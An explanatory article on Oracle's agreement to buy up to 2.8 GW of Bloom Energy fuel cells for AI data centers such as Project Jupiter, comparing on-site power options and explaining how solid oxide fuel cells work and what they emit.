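# Oracle's 2.8 GW fuel-cell agreement with Bloom Energy for AI data centers

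## The two companies and the agreement

In April 2026 Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, reached a framework agreement with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells. Oracle intends to buy up to 2.8 gigawatts (GW) of Bloom's equipment for its data centers in the United States, and it had already ordered 1.2 GW when Bloom announced the agreement. The fuel cells make electricity from natural gas next to the data center, so Oracle does not have to wait for power from the public grid. Oracle wants most of the 2.8 GW for a single campus, Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle leases the campus, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will use it.

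### Oracle and its need for power

Oracle first became known for database software. The fuel cells are for its cloud division, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which rents out machines in Oracle's data centers so that customers can run their programs without buying and housing their own. AI companies have become very large customers of cloud providers because they need enormous numbers of specialized chips to train their models and to answer users. When Bloom Energy (2025) announced its first order from Oracle, Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president in the cloud division, already referred to "our large gigawatt AI data centers."

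The electricity demand comes from the chips. A current AI chip draws about a kilowatt or more, roughly as much as a microwave oven, for most of the day and night. A large campus holds hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with the equipment that connects and cools them.

Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*, described Project Jupiter as a 2.45 GW campus built for OpenAI and put Oracle's AI backlog at $664 billion. Backlog is the revenue a supplier expects from contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. Oracle's lease of the campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press. Oracle earns the money in its backlog only as it makes working computers available to customers. Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public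 hearing on Project Jupiter*, reported in early November that the buildings already standing there had no power.

The developer of the campus is a unit of Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Oracle leases the site. But the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing the power, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Another company, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, is developing the power plant and has applied for its air permit.

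### Bloom Energy and its fuel cells

Bloom's main product is the solid oxide fuel cell, a ceramic device that makes electricity from natural gas through a high-temperature chemical reaction, without burning it. The cells can also run on hydrogen or biogas, but those at Project Jupiter will use natural gas from pipelines, according to permit documents described in KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). The campus therefore needs a gas supply instead of a large grid connection.

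Bloom's fuel cells are modular, so customers can add power by installing more of them. Most customers use them for on-site generation, making electricity on their own premises instead of drawing it from the public grid. Bloom's main selling point for on-site generation is time to power, the time between deciding to build a data center and having electricity for it.

For its first Oracle order, in July 2025, Bloom promised to deliver on-site power for an entire data center within 90 days. Nine months later, Bloom Energy (2026) reported that it had delivered "a fully operational fuel cell system" to Oracle in 55 days. Bloom did not publish the size of the data center or the system, so the 55 days are weak evidence of how long it takes to install a gigawatt.

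The 2.8 GW that Oracle now intends to buy is nearly twice what Bloom Energy had deployed in total at the time of Oracle's first order, and about seven times what it had deployed for data centers. By its own count, Bloom then had 1.5 GW of equipment at more than 1,200 installations worldwide, an average of about 1.25 megawatts (MW) each. A little over 400 MW of that served data centers.

Bloom has grown quickly since. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.24 billion, up 138% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026), which implies revenue of about $520 million in the same quarter of 2025. Bloom also raised its 2026 revenue forecast for the third time, to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion. 24/7 Wall St. attributed the growth to AI data center customers in general. Oracle is one of them, but Bloom also has agreements with the data center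 operator Equinix and the utility American Electric Power, among others, so its revenue growth doesn't show how much equipment Oracle has received.

### Power, energy and capacity

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a data center uses it. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or a million kilowatts. Energy is the amount of electricity produced or used over a period. A plant running constantly at 1 GW produces one gigawatt-hour of energy in an hour and 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year of 8,760 hours. Utilities bill households for energy in kilowatt-hours, while companies announcing data centers nearly always give power in megawatts or gigawatts.

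According to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026), 1 GW is enough for about 750,000 US households at any one time, which works out to an average of about 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1.2 GW that Oracle has ordered would supply about 900,000 households and the full 2.8 GW about 2.1 million.

Those household figures assume that every fuel cell runs at full power, but in practice some will not. Installed capacity is the most power that all the equipment at a site could produce at once. Average output over a year is lower because machines stop for maintenance, the computers do not always draw their maximum power, and a data center that makes all its own electricity needs spare machines, since it cannot draw power from the grid when some fail.

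Suppose a site needs 80 MW on average and its owner installs 100 MW of fuel cells to be safe. The installed capacity is 100 MW, the average output is 80 MW, and both numbers are correct. Applied to the whole Oracle agreement, the same ratio (purely an illustration) makes a visible difference:

| | Running at full capacity | Averaging 80% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW ordered | 10.5 TWh a year | 8.4 TWh a year |
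| 2.8 GW intended | 24.5 TWh a year | 19.6 TWh a year |
| Households supplied by 2.8 GW | 2.1 million | 1.7 million |

The 2.8 GW in the agreement is the maximum fuel-cell capacity Oracle expects to buy. Its data centers could use much less electricity than those fuel cells could produce.

### What Bloom announced in April

Bloom announced the agreement on 13 April 2026, saying that Oracle "intends to procure up to 2.8 gigawatts (GW) of Bloom's fuel cell systems." This wording describes a plan with an upper limit, and the announcement includes no minimum. The agreement is a master services agreement, a framework contract that sets general terms for separate orders the parties place later.

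Bloom Energy said that 1.2 GW of the 2.8 GW, or 43%, was already contracted, with deployment under way and continuing into 2027. In April, Oracle was still only planning to buy the other 1.6 GW.

Bloom described the whole 1.2 GW as "now deploying" at the top of the announcement, but further down wrote only that deployment had begun. It did not say how many megawatts had been installed by that date, or whether equipment counts as deployed when it leaves the factory, reaches the site or first produces electricity.

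Bloomberg reported in its headline that Oracle was buying power from Bloom, but Bloom described the deal as one for fuel cell systems. A company that buys electricity typically pays for each kilowatt-hour and leaves the seller to run the plant, while one that buys the machines has to find fuel for them and carries more of the risk if they stand idle. Bloom's announcement includes no price, and the word "procure" could mean either a purchase or a lease.

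Bloom did not name a site. Its announcement referred to "Oracle projects in the U.S." and did not mention Project Jupiter or OpenAI. The connection to New Mexico became public two weeks later, on 27 April, with the news that Project Jupiter would use fuel cells. Some accounts give that date for the 2.8 GW agreement, but the agreement dates from 13 April at the latest.

### Timeline

- **24 July 2025:** Bloom announces its first order from Oracle, for on-site power at selected US data centers.
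- **28 October 2025:** Oracle and Bloom agree on a warrant, a right for Oracle to buy Bloom shares at a fixed price until a set date. Bloom announces the terms on 30 October.
- **9 April 2026:** Bloom issues the warrant to Oracle.
- **13 April 2026:** Bloom announces the agreement for up to 2.8 GW, with 1.2 GW contracted.
- **27 April 2026:** Project Jupiter switches to Bloom fuel cells.
- **3 June 2026:** Oracle announces a new air permit application for the fuel cells, which replace a design with gas turbines and diesel generators, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*.
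- **17 July 2026:** KANW reports that the New Mexico Environment Department (NMED), which decides on the permit, will open a public hearing on 19 October.
- **17 September 2026:** The New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously lifts a stay on the permit and rejects an environmental group's challenge, according to Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.
- **24 September 2026:** Reuters reports that Oracle has sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control may keep it from meeting its obligations. The reason is possible delay in securing power. Oracle remains the tenant, and says the project is on schedule.
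- **16 October 2026:** Oracle and Yucca Growth Infrastructure propose a revised design that would lower the plant's permitted emissions, the most it may legally emit in a year, by about 35%. The figure comes from their press release, carried as WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*.
- **5 November 2026:** Gentin reports that the state and the developers have asked to delay the public hearing. It is the first time the developers have sought to slow the permit's timetable.

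On 13 April, Bloom described deployment for Oracle as under way. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that six months later construction had not started on Project Jupiter's microgrid, the local power system that will hold its fuel cells. The developers were still waiting for a decision on the air permit. Any fuel cells producing electricity for Oracle under the agreement by mid-October were therefore at other sites.

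## Choosing between the grid, gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Not all of Oracle's AI campuses use fuel cells. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has ten gas turbines on site. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that another OpenAI campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than five hundred gas engines. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centers and their power equipment. Project Jupiter's first design also used turbines.

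A data center developer works out how much power the site needs and when, then asks the local utility for a connection. If the utility can't connect the site in time, the developer compares gas turbines, engines and fuel cells for generating electricity on site.

### How much power, and by when

The estimate starts with the computers' power demand and adds cooling, electrical losses and, if the site has no grid connection, spare generators. In Shackelford County, the computers need 1.4 GW and the engines have an installed capacity of 2.3 GW, 64% more. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling, since developers in Texas commonly plan for 1.4 to 1.5 times the computers' demand. Spare generators add another 10 to 17%.

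The number of spares depends on the size of each machine. For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 MW each or nine turbines of 30 MW each, so that one machine can fail while another is out for maintenance. The largest gas turbines produce about 400 MW each, so a site relying on one would need a second power plant as its spare.

Developers can also save money by tolerating more outages. The US grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, which leaves about six hours a year without power. *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99% availability, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Few on-site plants could match the grid's availability at a reasonable price, so the lower target has made them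 much easier to justify.

A customer usually sets the date by which a data center needs power. Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company, agreed to deliver computing to Microsoft in nine installments during 2025 and 2026. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports in its profile *Nebius Vineland* that Microsoft can cancel an installment that arrives too late. Pandey and colleagues estimate an AI cloud's revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year, so a developer may well prefer a more expensive power source that starts six months sooner.

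### What the utility can offer

When a developer requests a large connection, the utility's engineers study whether the new load would overload lines or destabilize the network. They then work out which lines, transformers and breakers the utility has to add. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before the engineers finish it.

The resulting date can be many years away. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait for power is up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Because seven years is the top of the range in a very crowded market, it is a poor guide to the typical site. Some Virginia developers facing long waits have arranged their own power. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes how Vantage, whose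 utility could not connect it for many years, trucked in eight gas turbines. Vantage's data center has run on them since September 2025.

Utilities also miss the dates they agree to. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a utility that agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then delays delivery to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and breakers sooner. Developers increasingly have to post large deposits and guarantees for a connection, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

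Part of the wait for a grid connection is due to requests for data centers that nobody will build. Developers often send requests to several utilities and keep whichever connection comes first. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, and developers had no land for 68% of them, according to Pandey and colleagues.

The best-known queue statistics cover power plants, not data centers. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, counts plants waiting to connect to the transmission network. Their delays affect data centers indirectly, because a utility needs enough generation before it can promise power to a large new customer. The median time in these queues was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association.

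Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* reported that the queues have recently become shorter in most of the country. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, so shorter queues don't necessarily mean that more power has been connected. In August, S&P Global (2026) found that the Texas queue was still growing. A month later, S&P Global (2026) reported that more than a fifth of the projects still waiting nationwide had an approved connection agreement, and took this as an early sign that federal reforms were working.

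Even a signed agreement does not guarantee that a power plant will be built. In PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements since 2020. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame permit refusals, late equipment and failed financing. PJM's auction for 2027/28 left it about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. These PJM figures are stronger evidence of a shortage than the length of any queue, because speculative requests do not inflate them.

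### Comparing the machines

The prices and lead times below for small turbines, engines and fuel cells come from Pandey and colleagues' December 2025 article. Prices are per kilowatt of installed capacity unless the table gives another basis.

| | Waiting time | Price per kW | Efficiency | Air permit | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia | No plant to buy, but large deposits and guarantees | Depends on the grid's power plants | Usually for backup generators only | Substation and power line |
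| Large combined-cycle turbines | 4–6 years from planning to operation | About $3,500 per kW of data center | Over 60% | Heavy | Large plant with its own cooling |
| Small gas turbines | 12–36 months in late 2025, longer since | $1,500–2,000 | About 33–40% | Heavy at large sites | Compact |
| Gas engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | Heavy at large sites | More units; small ones can be stacked |
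| Fuel cells | Weeks to install; about 5 months from contract to first power at Vineland | $3,000–4,000 | About 49–57% | Lighter, but varies by state | Many small units on concrete pads |

The $3,500 is a rough, older estimate by the research group Epoch AI for a gas plant that could run a 1 GW data center, quoted in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. It is per kilowatt of data center capacity, not power plant capacity, so it is only loosely comparable with the prices below it.

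The efficiencies of simple turbines and engines are calculated here from other figures. Pandey and colleagues estimate that combined-cycle plants are 50 to 80% more efficient than simple turbines, which implies that simple turbines are 33 to 40% efficient. For engines, Holbrook and colleagues describe a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day that could supply about 750 MW. That implies a heat rate, the fuel energy needed for one kilowatt-hour, of roughly 8,600 British thermal units (BTU). Fuel cells need 6,000 to 7,000 BTU, compared with 3,412 for perfect conversion.

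**Grid connection.** The grid suits a developer who can wait, or who finds a utility with spare capacity. The power is usually cheaper than on-site generation, and the developer does not have to maintain a power plant. Many developers therefore generate power on site until the utility connects them, then keep the equipment as backup. Scott Strazik, chief executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova, told investors in October 2025 that he expected smaller units to be used this way and called them economically less efficient, S&P Global (2025) reported. GE Vernova sells both small and large turbines, but its large ones compete directly with fuel cells and engines.

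**Large combined-cycle turbines.** These plants use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. They get the most electricity from each unit of gas, so they suit an owner who expects to run the plant for decades. But buyers must wait years for the turbines. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It plans to raise production to 24 GW a year, which would clear the backlog in nearly five years. Construction takes about two years after the turbines arrive.

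**Small gas turbines.** Many of these are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Crews can install one in two to four weeks, and some models reach full power within ten minutes, so they can serve as backup later. Developers can also rent truck-mounted versions. But utilities want turbines too, and by September 2026 the earliest open delivery slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That date is for turbines in general, so some small models may be available sooner. A buyer who needs one sooner can take over another buyer's slot. In the clearest public example, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

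**Gas engines.** Data center developers have moved toward gas engines because many companies make them and utilities buy fewer of them than turbines. Engines also stay efficient at part load. Their disadvantage is maintenance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant would need about 500 engines and that its staff would have to service almost 40 a week.

**Fuel cells.** Bloom's fuel cells cost about twice as much as small turbines. At the prices in the table, 1.2 GW would cost $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion, against $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion for small turbines. (Oracle and Bloom have not published what Oracle pays.) The stacks inside the fuel cells also wear out after five or six years. But crews can install the machines in weeks, without the boilermakers and specialist welders needed to build large gas plants. Because they do not burn the gas, they also emit little air pollution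 apart from carbon dioxide. At a site in Wyoming, Google plans to use 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells alongside more than 1 GW of large turbines.

The low pollution matters because US air permits depend on potential to emit, the amount a plant would release if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a full federal-style review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. The threshold is 100 tons for some plants, including combined-cycle ones. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that gas generators with good pollution controls would reach 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. A gigawatt campus using them would far exceed 250 tons unless it accepted limits on its operation.

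Fuel cells can often stay below the limit, but how much time this saves depends on the state. Texas approved a proposed 560 MW Bloom plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. In Ohio, a 72.9 MW Bloom installation needed an air permit and a separate siting approval, and the City of Hilliard appealed the air permit.

The quick Texas approval also shows that a permit is weak evidence that a project will go ahead, because the plant's developer did not need a tenant, financing or a gas supply to obtain it. A signed equipment order with a deposit is a better sign that a developer has settled on a power source, and a firm gas delivery contract is better still. Pandey and colleagues found that the supplier with machines available and a credible delivery date usually wins the order, almost regardless of the other specifications.

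### Vineland: from engines to fuel cells

Like Project Jupiter, a large data center in Vineland, New Jersey, turned to Bloom in spring 2026. The French company DataOne is building the 300 MW site for Nebius, which will use it to supply Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract. The local utility provides only about 5 MW. In 2025 DataOne ordered 36 gas engines, totaling about 400 MW, from Bergen Engines in Norway, which shipped the first four that December.

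The air permit delayed the engines. New Jersey's environmental regulator found deficiencies in DataOne's application and asked how the data center was related to a neighboring glass factory. If the state had treated the two as a single source of pollution, the project would have faced a stricter federal review that could have added one or two years, according to Cleanview. New Jersey can also refuse permits for new facilities in communities it classes as overburdened, including Vineland.

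On 30 March 2026 DataOne told the regulator that it was considering another technology. It withdrew the engine application in May, according to *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* (Simon, 2026). On 20 May Nebius announced a $2.6 billion agreement with Bloom. The first project has an installed capacity of 328 MW, of which Bloom guarantees about 250 MW. The project would be roughly four times the size of Bloom's largest existing site, an 80 MW installation in South Korea.

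The companies gave different reasons for the change. DataOne's lawyer told the city planning board that the company dropped the engines because of public outcry over emissions, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. In their announcement, Nebius and Bloom Energy emphasized speed and low pollution. All of these reasons may be true, but the stalled permit and the Microsoft deadlines had already left DataOne little time. Seven of the nine installments depended on the on-site gas plant, according to a separate Cleanview analysis.

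Bloom now uses Vineland as proof of its speed. According to 董's article in the Chinese financial press, *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元*, Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, told investors in October 2026 that the project had won planning approval within three months of the contract and that the first power was ready two months later. The dates are plausible because Scott (2026), in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Powers Up First Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Block*, also reported in October that Nebius had switched on its first block of fuel cells. Five months is much shorter than the usual wait for a new turbine or engine.

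But the two months after approval probably exclude some construction time. The city issued two stop-work orders, alleging that construction of the fuel cell units and a gas storage tank had begun before it approved them, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. The city later approved the site plan, WHYY reported. The first block is also only part of a 328 MW plant. The first fuel cell power came about 19 months after DataOne and Nebius announced the data center in March 2025.

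DataOne ran gas generators at the site in the meantime. Simon reported in August 2026 that it had 62 truck-sized generators there, none with a permit, and that thermal drone footage showed at least 45 running. In September the state fined DataOne more than $1 million, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). Maintenance logs suggest that the first generators had started the previous October, although state inspectors saw none on a visit in December. A developer who switches to fuel cells to reduce air pollution may still burn gas in generators while waiting for them.

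Sridhar also told investors that Bloom's fuel cells need no air permit. That may be right for New Jersey, where a Bloom vice president had told the planning board that they were exempt. But the Ohio installation needed a permit, and Project Jupiter is still waiting for one in New Mexico. Even if they are exempt, the Vineland fuel cells would release about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly a million metric tons, as the same vice president confirmed.

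Nebius's revenue grew 571% in the third quarter of 2026, but data center delays affected the company, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). Nebius has several sites, so the delays alone are not evidence of a problem at Vineland.

### Is power the bottleneck?

Many people in the industry now believe that electricity is the main limit on AI's growth. CSIS agrees, describing access to advanced chips as a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

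Demand from US data centers drove gas turbine orders to 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). But *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) reports that data centers account for only about a quarter of Siemens Energy's gas turbine order book.

In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. Fuel cells accounted for about 3.8 GW, or 5%, and almost all of those were Bloom's.

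Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to be powering about 3 GW of computers in the US by the end of 2026, only 4% of the 75 GW on order. Cleanview, which checks construction with satellite images, also arrived at 3 GW for the end of the year. Because two separate counts agree, the 3 GW figure is fairly credible. The 75 GW figure depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and its judgment of which orders are firm, and SemiAnalysis sells that data to investors in the equipment makers.

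Some of the orders are certainly speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who pay deposits on turbines without a data center to put them in, and a resale market for turbines from failed projects. Neither would exist without real scarcity, but both make it hard to tell how much of an order book is actual demand. *Spurred by data centers, gas turbine capacity soars in the U.S.* (Jaffe, 2026) gives a more cautious measure. Of the 189 GW of gas-fired plants in development in the US, 52 GW were under construction in mid-2026, including 16.9 GW for data centers.

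Anson Ho and three colleagues, however, made a good case in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because AI companies can afford power from sources other than the grid. Their essay is listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page. Older figures in Asterisk put a gas plant for a 1 GW data center at about $3.5 billion, and the data center and its chips at about $30 billion. At those prices, doubling the cost of the plant would make the whole project only about 10% more expensive. Holbrook and colleagues now put the plant at about $5 billion, which does not change the conclusion much.

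The pace of construction also supports Epoch's side. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US alone to add 21 GW of data centers of all kinds in 2026, and the grid still supplies most of them. But they also predict that the grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027 and that on-site plants will power more than half of new US data centers from 2028. These forecasts come from the same firm that sells the on-site equipment data. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centers.

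Shortages of chips or money can also hold up a data center. CSIS's observation about idle chips applies to companies that already have large stocks of them. A company still waiting for processors or memory gains nothing from getting electricity early. For many developers, the first obstacle is finance. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want a long-term customer, customers want a credible construction schedule, and the developer needs money for equipment deposits before it can offer a credible schedule. Oracle and Nebius could get past this problem because they had OpenAI and Microsoft as customers.

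On balance, the evidence suggests that electricity is scarce enough to determine where companies build, which machines they buy and how much they pay, but the shortage has not stopped the industry from growing quickly. Individual projects can still be delayed, often by things that more spending cannot easily speed up. DataOne had paid for engines but could not get a permit to run them. At Project Jupiter, Oracle has a supplier for its fuel cells but is waiting for an air permit and a pipeline.

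## How a solid oxide fuel cell makes electricity

Project Jupiter is waiting for an air permit and a pipeline, both of which depend on how Bloom's fuel cells use natural gas. Like a turbine, a fuel cell takes in natural gas and air and produces carbon dioxide and water. In the fuel cell, the gas reacts across a layer of hot ceramic, and the reaction itself pushes electrons around a circuit. A turbine instead burns the gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator.

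### From pipeline gas to direct current

Pipeline gas is mostly methane (CH₄), with traces of sulfur, some of it from the odorant that gas companies add so that people can smell leaks. Sulfur would poison the nickel in the cells, so the gas first passes through an adsorbent that traps it. The adsorbent gradually fills up, and Bloom's technicians replace it during routine maintenance, according to Bloom Energy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The gas can arrive at low pressure; Bloom Energy (2026) specifies 12 to 18 pounds per square inch in its current data sheet.

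The clean gas then mixes with steam, and the two react on a hot catalyst:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Engineers call this steam reforming. The reaction absorbs heat, which the cells produce in excess. Some of the carbon monoxide then reacts with more steam to form carbon dioxide and another molecule of hydrogen, so one molecule of methane can yield four of hydrogen. Bloom's cells do not need the separate reformer that some other types of fuel cell use to prepare the gas.

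On the other side of the ceramic, air flows past an electrode called the cathode. Each oxygen molecule picks up four electrons there and splits into two oxide ions, which are oxygen atoms with a negative charge (O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻). The ceramic, usually a form of zirconia, lets these ions through but blocks gases and electrons. It conducts ions well only when very hot. ORNL, a US government laboratory, lists the operating temperature of Bloom's fuel cells as above 800 °C.

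The ions cross to the fuel side, where they react with hydrogen at the other electrode, the anode:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

The freed electrons cannot pass through the ceramic, so they flow through an external circuit to the cathode. They flow in one direction, so the output is direct current. Inverters then convert it to the alternating current that most buildings use.

The water leaves the anode as steam, and the machine can reuse some of it for reforming. Completely reforming one molecule of methane takes two molecules of steam and yields four of hydrogen, which then produce four of steam in the cell. Bloom's machines therefore need no outside water in normal operation. The overall reaction is CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, the same as for burning methane.

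### Cells, stacks and modules

A single cell produces less than one volt. Bloom connects many cells into stacks, arranges the stacks in columns, and builds the columns into power modules. Its standard unit, the Energy Server, has a capacity of 325 kW, weighs 13 metric tons and is about 9 meters long. The 1.2 GW that Oracle has ordered would take about 3,700 of these units, and the full 2.8 GW about 8,600.

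A plant made of many small units loses little capacity when one fails. If one Energy Server stops in a 100 MW plant, the plant loses 0.3% of its capacity, while a plant with nine large turbines loses 11% when one stops. Technicians can also replace a power module while the rest of the system keeps running.

Bloom Energy reports that its systems installed after 2020 without spare units have been available in operation about 99.9% of the time, which means nearly nine hours of downtime a year. The US grid does slightly better on average, at 99.93%. Bloom estimates that a plant designed with spare units can get close to 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. That estimate holds only if units fail independently. A loss of gas pressure or a fault in shared controls could stop every unit at once, including the spares.

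Spare units also add to the cost. The Vineland plant has 31% more installed capacity than guaranteed output, though some of the difference probably allows for aging as well as breakdowns.

### Efficiency, heat rate and carbon dioxide

Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that comes out as electricity. Heat rate expresses the same thing as fuel per kilowatt-hour:

heat rate (Btu per kWh) = 3,412 ÷ efficiency

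The 3,412 is the number of British thermal units (Btu) in one kilowatt-hour.

The energy in a fuel can be stated as its higher or lower heating value. The higher value includes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. The lower value leaves that heat out, so efficiency calculated from it is higher. Manufacturers usually quote efficiency on the lower value, but American gas companies bill on the higher one. For the gas in Bloom's data sheet, the higher value is about 10.7% larger.

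At an efficiency of 54% (lower heating value), one megawatt-hour of electricity works out as follows:

- **Gas, lower heating value:** 3.412 million Btu ÷ 0.54 = 6.32 million Btu
- **Gas, higher heating value:** 6.32 million × 1.107 = 7.0 million Btu
- **Carbon dioxide:** 7.0 million Btu × 117 lb per million Btu = about 820 lb, or 370 kg

These results fit Bloom Energy's data sheet, which gives an efficiency of 53 to 65%, a heat rate of 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kWh and carbon dioxide emissions of 679 to 833 lb per MWh. The 54% is near the bottom of the efficiency range, so it is a cautious figure for planning a gas supply.

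A standard American Society of Mechanical Engineers performance test verified the 65% efficiency at the top of the range, according to an earlier data sheet (Bloom Energy, 2023). The carbon dioxide figures are not fully independent of the efficiency figures, because Bloom Energy calculates them from gas consumption, according to its 2019 note. If a machine uses more gas than expected, its emissions rise by the same proportion.

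The Vineland figure of 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year works out to 1,000 lb per MWh if the plant delivers its guaranteed 250 MW all year, which is well above the range in the data sheet. If all 328 MW of installed capacity runs all year, the�rate is 762 lb per MWh, well within that range. A number as round as 1,000 suggests that someone multiplied the guaranteed output by a rule-of-thumb emission rate, so the Vineland figure is weak evidence that the machines perform worse than Bloom advertises.

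The table compares fuel cells, turbines and engines on the same basis. The turbine and engine figures are the SemiAnalysis efficiencies and heat rates used earlier, converted with the factors above.

| | Efficiency (lower heating value) | Gas per MWh (higher heating value) | CO₂ per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, best case | 65% | 5.8 million Btu | 679 lb |
| New combined-cycle turbine | 60% | 6.3 million Btu | about 740 lb |
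| Bloom at 54% | 54% | 7.0 million Btu | about 820 lb |
| Bloom, worst case | 53% | 7.1 million Btu | 833 lb |
| Gas engine | about 44% | 8.6 million Btu | about 1,000 lb |
| Simple-cycle turbine | 33–40% | 9.4–11.4 million Btu | about 1,100–1,340 lb |

SemiAnalysis gives fuel cells a heat rate of 6,000 to 7,000 Btu per kWh, which is equivalent to an efficiency of 49 to 57%. The efficiency is this low because the heat rate appears to be based on the fuel's higher heating value. Using the lower heating value, the same fuel cells are 54 to 63% efficient.

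Bloom's fuel cells use less gas than engines and simple turbines. Whether they use less than a large combined-cycle plant depends on the cells' condition. At 54% efficiency, they use about 11% more. Bloom claims efficiency similar to combined-cycle plants only after counting the electricity those plants lose in power lines. A combined-cycle plant built next to the data center would avoid most of those losses too.

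### Why nitrogen oxides are low but carbon dioxide is not

Nitrogen oxides form mainly in very hot flames, where nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. A fuel cell runs several hundred degrees cooler than those flames, and the nitrogen passes along the cathode without reacting. The data sheet lists 0.003 lb of nitrogen oxides per MWh. SemiAnalysis's estimate for gas generators with good pollution controls works out to about 0.22 lb per MWh, or about 70 times as much.

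By the data sheet's figures, 1.2 GW of fuel cells running at full power all year would emit about 16 tons of nitrogen oxides and about 68 tons of carbon monoxide, so counting only nitrogen oxides would understate a large plant's air pollution. Sulfur emissions are negligible because the adsorbent has already removed the sulfur, and it leaves the site as solid waste.

Carbon dioxide cannot be avoided in the same way. Each molecule of methane contains one carbon atom, and nearly all of that carbon leaves the machine as carbon dioxide whether the gas burns or not. A more efficient machine emits less per megawatt-hour only because it uses less gas. These figures also leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

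### Capturing the carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is easier to capture from a fuel cell than from a gas turbine. A gas turbine burns fuel in air, and nitrogen dilutes the carbon dioxide to a few percent of the exhaust. In a fuel cell, the ceramic keeps the nitrogen on the air side, so the gas leaving the anode is mostly carbon dioxide and steam, with some unused fuel. Cooling this gas condenses the steam and leaves a fairly concentrated stream of carbon dioxide.

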